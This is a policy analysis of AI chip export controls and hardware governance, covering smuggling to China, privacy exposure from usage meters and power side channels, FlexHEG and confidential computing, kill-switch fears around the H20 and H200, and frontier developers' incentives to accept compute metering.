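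### Being barred does not make a buyer dangerous

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips there. Many of them were H200s, The Wire China reported. The announcement changed the H200's legal status but not what buyers in China wanted to do with it.

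Rules can also tighten suddenly. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a new licence rule for Malaysia and four other countries that exempts only buyers with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian hospital ordering chips that week became a restricted buyer, even though its patients and software had not changed.

Much of the smuggled computing power is probably used for ordinary commercial AI work. This is an inference from who wants so many chips, because none of the three estimates breaks the total down by use. Chinese AI companies have an obvious motive, since Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Middlemen also look for commercial customers. In one American case, a draft pitch was allegedly aimed at people who could find buyers needing chips for "AI, cloud, bit mining etc."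 (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

The largest alleged scheme may also have had a commercial customer. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that the technology company Alibaba was one of several end customers for the Supermicro servers, and that OBON, a company in Bangkok, was the intermediary. Alibaba denies any relationship with Supermicro or OBON and says its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips. The indictment names neither Alibaba nor OBON, and American authorities have not publicly accused either, as Quartz (2026) noted.

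There is also good evidence of military demand. The business-intelligence firm WireScreen examined 3,800 Chinese procurement records for high-end chips and computing. About 500 showed military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. Some of the units worked on nuclear-explosion simulations and cyberattacks. But the records show attempts to buy, which may not have led to deliveries, and they go back to 2019, before the controls began. Finding military units in 500 of 3,800 records therefore doesn't establish that 13% of smuggled computing power is military.

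Confirmed purchases are tiny. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents it could find, so the real number is almost certainly higher.

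Nvidia responded to the WireScreen findings by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records showed. This is a fair point about training leading AI models, but it doesn't hold for military use in general. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that a few thousand smuggled chips could go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. A buyer of 56 chips could therefore be more dangerous than a buyer of 50,000, depending on what each uses them for.

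The lack of confirmed cases of military use of smuggled chips is not very reassuring either. Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, and judged that the agency would struggle to uncover such use.

### What risk to assign

The assessor should give each group of buyers two scores, one for whether the rules bar it and another for how much of its computing power is used for dangerous work. The first score changes with the law. Before setting the second, the assessor needs to decide what counts as harm.

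The stated targets of the original 2022 controls were military modernisation, nuclear weapons, intelligence and surveillance. Some lawmakers are concerned about a wider harm. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott called it unacceptable that Chinese developers were using American chips abroad to speed up their models, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). On that view, a commercial company training a leading Chinese model poses a high risk, while an online shop running its recommendations on smuggled chips still poses very little.

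Under the narrower definition, a reasonable starting estimate for the dangerous share of barred buyers' computing power is 10%, with a range of 5% to 30%. These figures are a judgement. The share should be higher than among permitted buyers, because military customers who cannot buy openly have to evade the controls, but the volumes suggest that commercial customers buy most of the computing power. A middleman's score should be the average of his customers' scores, weighted by how much computing power each one buys. If the final customer is a weapons laboratory, the assessor should use the laboratory's score instead.

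To see what the separate scores do to a forecast, take a market of 100,000 H100-equivalents in which barred buyers hold 3,000. Suppose that 1% of the permitted computing power is dangerous, which is 970 H100-equivalents. If every barred buyer moves to ungoverned chips, the share of dangerous computing that leaves with them is:

| Dangerous share of barred computing power | Dangerous H100-equivalents that leave | Share of all dangerous computing that leaves |
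|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 13% |
| 10% | 300 | 24% |
| 30% | 900 | 48% |
| 100% (barred treated as dangerous) | 3,000 | 76% |

With the 10% figure, three-quarters of the dangerous work is still on governed chips, run by buyers who would pass a location check. An assessor who treats every barred buyer as dangerous would instead report that three-quarters of it had moved to chips without governance features.

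## Companies that want to keep their workloads confidential

A bank or a drug company may obey every rule about AI chips and still not want outsiders to see how it uses them. How many such companies would avoid governed chips depends on what the usage meters on the chips record, and proposals are often vague about that.

### What usage records give away

An hourly log of chip use could reveal to a competitor what a company is doing with its chips. Suppose the log shows that 4,000 H100s ran at full load for 45 days and then stopped together. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the competitor could estimate that the company had used 6 × 10²⁴ operations on one training run. At $2 per chip-hour, the run's 4.32 million chip-hours cost about $8.6 million. The run's end date would hint at when a product might launch. If the load on the chips then rose every morning and fell every night,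 the competitor could also guess how popular the new model was and roughly where its users lived.

A yearly total hides nearly all of this. If the company used 60 million chip-hours over the year, the training run was 7% of them, and nobody could identify it from the total. The exception is a company that bought its chips for a single project, because its total shows the size of that project.

Usage logs don't normally contain client data. A hospital's hourly log, for example, doesn't include patients' names. But the timing of usage can be sensitive for a firm with few clients. If a laboratory screens drugs for one manufacturer, a jump in its computing load suggests that the manufacturer's project has moved to a new stage.

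### What researchers have recovered from power and timing

A classifier can tell training from other work using only basic hardware readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia GPU. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, and it did almost as well with only five seconds of data. It had no access to the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the training data. It mislabelled about 3% of the other work as training, so a bank running 1,000 non-training jobs might have to explain about 30 of them.

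Rahman and Tajdari call these readings privacy-preserving. The readings do keep a model's contents private, but they don't protect a company that wants to hide that it is training a model at all. Most of the nine readings also appear in NVIDIA's list for its Fleet Intelligence agent, so anyone with that agent's data could probably run a similar classifier if the agent takes readings often enough.

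An outsider can learn almost as much without any software on the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the power draw of a whole facility. In a big training run, thousands of chips finish each step together, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their method detects that rhythm. In simulated data with two meter readings a second, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

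A model's design is harder to work out. *Energon* (2025) used power and heat readings available to an ordinary user of a shared GPU to infer basic features of a language model's design, such as its layers and attention heads. The tests used public models, so the method might do worse on a secret one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which one tenant of a shared GPU learns the types and order of layers in another tenant's model from small delays as the chip switches between their work.

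Detailed performance counters reveal more about the software, but reading them slows the work. Rahman and Tajdari cite a tool called WAVE that distinguished model families with 87–93% accuracy but made the work take at least 13 times as long, a slowdown no business would accept in continuous use.

The most worrying results for a hospital or a law firm come from two studies, cited by Gargiulo and Kulp, that reconstructed what users had written. Both involved mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their specialised sub-networks, and both recovered the text from the record of which sub-networks handled it. Licence and location checks don't need that much detail, but a scheme for verifying exactly how a developer trained or ran a model might.

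The grades below are judgements, based on these results and the example of the 45-day training run.

| What the meter reports | What a reader could work out | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A signed yes or no to one question | Whether the company kept to that rule | Very low |
| A yearly total for a site | How busy the chips were | Low, unless the site has only one project |
| A yearly split between training and inference | Whether the company builds its own models, and how much it spends on them | Moderate |
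| An hourly log for each chip | The dates, size and likely cost of big training runs | High, but lower if the reader gets it a year late |
| Readings every second | All of that, plus the type of work at any moment | High |
| Records from inside the model | The model's design and possibly users' text | Very high |

### The cybersecurity objections

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, criticized the original Chip Security Act on several grounds, some much stronger than others.

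A mechanism that answers outsiders does give hackers something new to attack. A flaw in a location check could expose where government and military chips are. Old chips could keep the flaw for years, and security teams already struggle with equipment that is past its supported life. O'Gara and colleagues suggest running the mechanism on a simple, separate security component and using mathematical proofs to check the most important code, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A buyer who cares most about this risk should prefer the audit option in the March text, since a visiting inspector adds no code to the chip.

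The group's claim that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch is weak. It rests on a clause in the Senate bill that only required two departments to study whether it was feasible to modify illegally acquired chips.

The Center also warned of extra components, higher power consumption and slower chips. This criticism doesn't apply to a location check or Fleet Intelligence, which can both run as light software on existing chips, but it is fairer for more ambitious designs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimated that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, the equivalent of losing 300 chips out of 10,000.

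Leaks are a separate worry because they can happen even if nobody hacks the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data becomes easier to leak once a company shares it with a government agency, and that a body holding many companies' records is an obvious target. They recommend that a mechanism disclose only specified facts, to as few people as possible, with the owner's knowledge and consent. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the log at the site unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or sending it to the regulator only after a set delay. With a one-year delay, the model described in the log would probably be on sale by the time the regulator read it, but the regulator would also learn of violations a year late.

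Whether chip governance can work at isolated sites depends on how often the regulator wants data. Carrying files by hand is enough for a yearly total or a batch of licences. Petrie and Aarne also suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel only one way. Neither method would work for a regulator who wants a live feed.

In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Fifteen months later, it required neoclouds to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The two positions are consistent because the software is not secret and cannot switch anything off. The 2025 statement does not support an objection to open, read-only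 reporting.

### Proving a claim without showing the workload

Most of these complaints would shrink if a chip could prove that its owner had followed a rule without revealing anything else. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) have been proposed to do this. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each AI chip is paired with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what the chip does and checks it against the rule. A secure enclosure around both shows whether anyone has tampered with them. The data stay inside, and the guarantee processor issues a signed certificate that the owner can give to a regulator.

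Counting the operations in a training run that uses thousands of chips is hard, and separate counters cannot do it. Petrie and Aarne solve this by sending the count along with the data. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the chips whose results could have influenced its own chip's work, with the number of operations each has done. When its chip sends data to another, the processor sends the list too. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher number for those already on it.

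Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. A list with a separate count for each chip records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes only about 30 megabytes. The final certificate could confirm only that the run stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

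But FlexHEG protects the details of a computation better than it protects the data. A developer could stop a run just under the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect data from outside, perhaps by sampling it, or that the developer wait, possibly for months, before using it. A company with confidential training data won't like either choice.

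A company wrongly suspected because of a false alarm could write a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm, rather than reveal what it was running. This would show that the check was at fault.

FlexHEG is mostly unbuilt. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, but a complete system would also need the enclosure, an open-source guarantee processor and a reliable way to describe workloads. They estimate that a major independent research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also rated on-chip metering as still needing research.

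Even a finished design would take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding the parts to leading chips would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer seriously starts, so if one started now, the new chips would take over between 2030 and 2034. Parts added to existing servers could arrive sooner, but with weaker protection against tampering. A forecast for the next two or three years should therefore assume that FlexHEG does nothing to keep buyers who want confidentiality on governed chips.

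### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is much further along. The processor encrypts a program's memory and isolates it, so the cloud company running the machine cannot read the program's data. The hardware also signs a statement of which software it loaded, and an outsider can check the signature. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure already sells AI inference of this kind and publishes a policy that specifies the approved models and software. Anthropic has published a similar technical approach.

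A signed list of the software loaded at start-up proves little about what happened afterwards. Two 2026 papers address this. _PAL*M_ proposes a way to certify facts about a model's training and datasets. _Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution_ describes a system that ties a program's inputs and outputs to a signed record of how it ran.

The technique has two gaps that matter for regulation. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. A company can also certify one program while running another elsewhere, so the technique can prove that an approved job ran, but not that the company did nothing else with its chips.

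Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory let a company prove statements about its workloads without revealing the information behind them, using mathematics alone. For AI, they remain "egregiously expensive", according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank IFP. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is even harder to prove than inference, because it takes a long time and often involves randomness.

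### What companies already accept

Companies that rent chips already let cloud providers monitor their usage. Ansari notes that providers record chip-hours, the type and arrangement of the chips, power draw and network traffic, and use the records for billing and fraud detection. A tenant who accepts this will find it hard to argue that a yearly total is too intrusive. Some neoclouds may also be giving Nvidia lists of their customers, which it demands before allocating chips, according to a second-hand account in Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026).

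This evidence has limits. A tenant chooses its provider, signs a contract with it and can leave, so it may trust that provider with an hourly log but object to the same log going to a chip maker or a foreign government. Firms that care most about secrecy may have bought their own chips to avoid this kind of observation, so the behaviour of cloud customers is a poor guide to theirs.

Richard Rudometkin, the reseller with customers in Malaysia, was happy to go along with Nvidia's tracking requirement and promise Fleet Intelligence if it helped win export approval. He told Martin he was worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Tracking software is a small concession for a seller waiting on licences, but most of the exposure would fall on the customers who run work on the chips. His answer is good evidence that sellers will accept tracking, but weak evidence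 about whether a customer such as a Malaysian bank would.

### Real objections and bargaining positions

An assessor can test a confidentiality objection by offering a fix. If a bank objects that an hourly log would reveal its projects, the assessor can offer to accept a yearly total, or a log that stays on site for a year. A bank with a real confidentiality problem should be interested. If it rejects every version and asks for an exemption or lower prices, it is probably bargaining. But the assessor first needs to rule out that the bank is refusing because it expects the yearly total to turn into an hourly log later, a fear that has some basis after what happened with Fleet Intelligence.

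A company's past spending is better evidence of how much it values secrecy than a letter to a regulator or a statement from its trade association, because spending is harder to fake. Some companies already pay extra for confidential computing, or keep sensitive work on their own isolated servers when renting would be cheaper, which shows that they value secrecy. A company that runs the same work on an ordinary shared cloud has shown that it does not.

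The assessor should also check that the objection applies to the feature in question. A complaint about kill switches is no reason to avoid a read-only meter, and a complaint about leaked workloads is no reason to avoid a location check. Mismatched objections are common, partly because trade associations write one response for many members, so the assessor should ask which members hold the data at issue.

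Finally, a buyer can accept a feature it dislikes in exchange for something it wants. Rudometkin's customers might prefer no tracking but accept it to get chips sooner. In the forecast, they count as staying on governed chips only while tracking gets them faster approval. If every supplier's customers get approval equally fast, Rudometkin's customers lose that reason to accept tracking.

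## Governments and companies that fear being switched off

A government that dislikes metering can ask for a yearly total instead of an hourly log. Remote disabling leaves less room for compromise. Longer licences or a right of appeal would delay a shutdown, but someone abroad could still order one.

### What a small chance of a shutdown costs

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an outsider will permanently disable its chips. The chance of losing them within four years is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If the buyer would lose only the hardware, the expected loss is about 4% of the price, or $1,200 on a $30,000 chip. If the shutdown would also halt a tax office or a phone network, and the total loss would be ten times the price of the hardware, the expected loss is about 39% of the price, or $11,800 a chip.

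The 4% is an overestimate, because a chip disabled in its fourth year was nearly due for replacement anyway. If a chip's value falls evenly to zero over the four years, the figure is about 2%. But the disruption doesn't shrink as the chips age. A tax office that loses its computers is in as much trouble in the fourth year as in the first.

The result also depends heavily on the yearly chance, which nobody can look up.

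| Yearly chance of a shutdown | Chance over four years | Expected loss, hardware only | Expected loss at ten times the hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% of the price | 4% of the price |
| 1% | 3.9% | 4% | 39% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 19% | 185% |

A close American ally might put the chance of its chips being switched off at 0.1%, and a rival might put it at 5%. Given how much it would lose in a shutdown, the rival should in principle be willing to pay almost three times the normal price for a chip that nobody can switch off.

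Even these figures may be too low. A deliberate shutdown would probably come during a political dispute, when replacements would be hardest to buy. The foreign power might also win a concession in trade talks just by hinting at a shutdown, a loss to the buyer that the calculation leaves out.

A buyer should count only the risk that a governance feature adds, because Washington can already hurt a customer by blocking sales of new chips and software support. The added risk is losing the use of existing machines, which a customer under an embargo can keep running while it looks for another supplier.

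A buyer can also split its purchases. If a government keeps 500 ungoverned chips for its tax office and emergency services, losing the use of its other 9,500 would be expensive but bearable. Forecasts should therefore count the ungoverned chips bought rather than the buyers who want them, since even a very worried buyer may move only a small part of its computing power. That part could be the most sensitive, which would be a problem for regulators.

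### China's reaction to the H20

In 2025 China objected to remote disabling before any law required chips to allow it. The dispute was over the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April and lifted the block in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025).

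On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that let manufacturers control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator was concerned because American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and because unnamed American experts had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

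The summons was not itself a penalty, and the likely fine was at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal security review would have been much worse. The American memory chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023. Geopolitechs noted that some critical infrastructure operators then had to remove Micron's products, and that other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it.

When the regulator acted, the Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction, and it does not require a kill switch. But the Chinese worry had some basis, because Bill Foster had told Reuters that spring that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from booting.

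Buyers can react to a proposal years before it becomes law. Comparing sales just before and just after a mandate will miss the buyers who have already left, so the comparison should start before the first public proposal.

### Nvidia's "No Backdoors" post

Nvidia gave a fuller answer that August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could use as easily as its owner. It compared the idea to a car dealership keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It also rejected the comparison with "find my phone" and remote wiping, saying those are optional software features that the user controls.

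The security argument is strong against a switch that obeys remote commands, since anyone who stole the command key could stop every chip at once. It is weaker against offline licensing. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could issue extra licences, which would keep chips running that ought to stop. To shut down honest customers, an attacker would have to stop the issuer from sending renewals until the current licences ran out.

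A suspicious government cannot confirm from the blog post that a chip lacks a hidden function. Nvidia's defence of optional software is also less convincing now that the company requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence.

### From discouraging the H20 to restricting the H200

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the guidance was strongest against state enterprises or private firms using it for government or national-security work.

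The Financial Times reported another motive. According to Engadget's summary, *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, three Chinese regulators found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and stepped up their efforts to promote Chinese chips. Notebookcheck reported that within a week of the remarks, the internet regulator had told companies such as Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to halt new H20 orders on security grounds.

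The dispute then moved to the more powerful H200, for which Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026. From December 2025 through May 2026, Washington approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million they had sought, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But on 14 July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

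Beijing had been restricting purchases but began to relent that month. It planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*. In August, ByteDance and Tencent, another large internet company, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the chips the US had licensed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

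By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

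### Fear of the feature or support for Chinese chips

China may have resisted these chips because it feared tracking and shutdown, or because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The 2025 guidance fits the first explanation fairly well, because it was strictest for government and security work, where a shutdown or a leak would do the most damage. If China had cared only about sales for Chinese chip makers, it would have had less reason to single out those uses.

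The 2026 restrictions look much more like industrial policy. AsiaOne reported that officials told companies they could have limited quantities of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips are weakest in training. A backdoor would be at least as worrying in training as in inference, so fear of one doesn't explain well why officials would allow Nvidia chips for training.

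The timing is also evidence against fear of tracking as the reason for Beijing's restrictions. Beijing relaxed them in July 2026, when the Chip Security Act was much closer to passing than it had been a year earlier. The government might have feared tracking and still relaxed them because its companies were desperate for computing power, but only if it considered the shortage more serious than the risk.

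The motive for the rule keeping chips outside the mainland is less clear, because the rule both protects the home market for Chinese chips and keeps suspect hardware away from important Chinese networks.

Chinese companies themselves show little sign of fear. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that American rules still allow, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese firms had shunned a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025, but Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reported that they thought it too expensive for its performance, so their refusal is weak evidence of distrust in American hardware. After Nvidia discontinued the 6000D and the shortage worsened, its price in China reportedly doubled.

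Three months after Washington cut off sales of the H20, Lutnick said openly that it wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. A government that fears losing its supply in this way will want its own chips whether or not Nvidia's contain an off switch, so removing a governance feature would not win it back.

Future decisions could separate the explanations better than the record so far.

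| Event | If Beijing mainly fears the feature | If Beijing mainly wants to support Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| American law bans remote disabling | It relaxes its import limits | It keeps them |
| An Nvidia chip passes a Chinese security inspection | It admits the chip freely | It still sets a quota |
| Chinese factories can meet domestic demand | It still allows foreign chips for harmless work | It tightens the limits for all work |
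| A foreign chip with no governance feature comes on sale | It treats the chip better than Nvidia's | It treats both alike |

For now, a reasonable estimate is that fear of governance features accounts for about 20% of the sales Nvidia has lost to China's restrictions, with a range of 5% to 40%. Attributing all the lost sales to that fear would greatly overstate how many customers similar features would drive away elsewhere.

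### Whether other countries would follow

CSIS treats the H20 dispute as an early example of a wider problem. It argues that as more American chips come with built-in enforcement, more governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for suppliers that seem neutral. It expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, even if their products are no better. Beijing could also try to persuade nonaligned countries that even limited tracking is American overreach.

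CSIS compares chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, all friendly to the United States, have dropped or reconsidered purchases of the jet, partly because they worry about American control through its software. CSIS also lists rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy among their reasons, so the example doesn't show how much the software mattered. Buyers also have far fewer alternatives to Nvidia's chips than to the F-35, which they can replace with a capable European fighter. Moving to AMD would not help, because AMD is American too.

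If an ungoverned chip costs the same as a governed one but does only 60% as much work, replacing 10,000 governed chips would take 16,667 ungoverned ones and add 67% to the hardware bill, before any extra electricity. A buyer who would lose ten times the price of the hardware in a shutdown would switch only if it thought the yearly chance of a shutdown was above about 1.7%. For a buyer who would lose only the hardware, the threshold is 24%.

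Software adds to the cost of switching. Part of the H200's advantage in training comes from Nvidia's software, so a buyer who switches may have to rewrite and retest programs that already work. The buyer would also have to pay up front for staff who know the new system, to avoid a shutdown that may never happen.

Supply is an even tighter limit. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500s, but Nvidia may be able to make only three million for the whole world in 2027. If Chinese companies want so many weakened American cards, Chinese chip makers probably have few good chips to spare for Malaysia or the Gulf. European and Israeli suppliers would need years to fill the gap. By CSIS's own figures, designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and Taiwan's TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A newcomer would have to compete with Nvidia for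 space in TSMC's factories.

These limits matter less for small orders. A defence ministry that wants 2,000 chips for secret work can accept slow ones, and a Chinese supplier could provide that many even during a shortage. Beijing might also export chips at a loss to gain influence. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said he does not want Huawei, China's leading AI-chip maker, to have a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Over the next few years, the CSIS argument is therefore more convincing for small, sensitive government purchases than for whole national markets.

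### What sovereign buyers might demand

In March 2026 Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for American technology companies, wrote in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that traditional allies were already telling American vendors not to bother applying for contracts. He predicted that Chinese firms would sell their chips as "tracking-free". He also objected that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would report what tasks chips were running.

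Flynn named no country or contract, and his examples of governments switching involve software. His members would also have to carry out the tracking. The article is fair evidence that vendors worry about losing sales, but it gives no number to use in a forecast. A signed order would be much better evidence if the buyer were a named government that had paid more or accepted slower chips and given American control as its reason.

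A government may stay on governed chips if its contract limits the damage from a shutdown. It could ask to inspect the firmware, or require an agreed court to approve any shutdown. With offline licensing, it could ask for a year's licences in advance, which would give it up to a year to find other chips. That might cut its potential loss from ten times the hardware price to twice the price. At a 1% yearly chance of a shutdown, the expected loss over four years would then fall from 39% of the hardware price to about 8%.

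This concession would make the regulator slower to control forbidden projects. Licence stocks of that length make most sense for buyers the regulator already trusts, such as allied governments, and many of those buyers would put the chance of a shutdown well below 1% even without them.

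## Frontier AI developers and the metering of their own clusters

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and each typically uses more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Five such companies with 100,000 chips each would have as much computing power as 5,000 buyers with 100 chips each. If one of the five avoided metering, a regulator would have no metering data for a fifth of the group's computing power. For the same amount to go unmetered among the small buyers, 1,000 of them would have to decide separately to avoid metering.

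A scheme for catching smugglers can mostly ignore these companies. A scheme for finding out who is training what depends almost entirely on them.

### What metering would cost a developer

An hourly usage log already reveals the dates and size of training runs, and a log detailed enough to verify a slowdown would reveal much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log that lists each research job's owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. The public would see only totals and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects, but an outside auditor would check the underlying records. If the same auditor worked for several developers, a careless employee of the auditor could leak one developer's methods to its rivals.

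Developers have less reason to worry about delay from a passive meter than from a licence. If a licensing fault stopped a developer's chips, its biggest loss might be falling behind a competitor whose chips kept running.

Developers also have reason to fear how a regulator would use metering records, because they can't predict the decisions those records would inform. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still so poor.

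Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that extra cost would become a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require the feature, and 20% if senior leaders are committed to it. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those thresholds are $30–60 million, $150 million and $600 million. Encrypting the links between chips, which would add about 3%, would therefore be too expensive for most developers to adopt voluntarily but tolerable if the law required it.

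### What a developer could gain

Metering appeals to frontier developers mainly because it could apply to their rivals too. O'Gara and colleagues describe how companies all race when they suspect their competitors of breaking a rule and fear falling behind if they follow it. Reliable evidence of compliance would ease that fear. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing development across the whole frontier. The signatories know this pressure first-hand, but they don't speak for their employers.

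Metering could also make a developer's promises believable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether it is doing so. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that checking almost any such promise requires audited records of all the developer's computing, because the obvious way to cheat is to use chips that the auditors don't know about.

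Regulators might relax other rules in return for metering. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government able to monitor how chips are used would have less need to restrict where they go, though they expect the government to demand very high confidence first. Chip makers would gain most, since they could sell to more countries. Developers that wanted to build data centres in those countries would also gain.

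A developer that expects an international treaty to pause AI training has a stronger reason to want working meters. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) notes that the technical tools for verification aren't ready. A pause today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, which better tools would let reopen for permitted work. He says he is not an expert, but the argument doesn't require much expertise.

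### The two-developer game

Suppose two equal developers are each deciding whether to accept metering. A developer loses *E* if it is metered and gains *R* if metering restrains its rival. The table shows one developer's annual payoff compared with a world without metering, in millions of dollars, if *E* is 30 and *R* is 50.

| | Rival is metered | Rival is unmetered |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is metered | *R* − *E* = 20 | −*E* = −30 |
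| Developer is unmetered | *R* = 50 | 0 |

The developer is $30 million better off without a meter, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so a voluntary scheme leaves both unmetered with a payoff of zero, although both would prefer the $20 million they would get if both accepted meters. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

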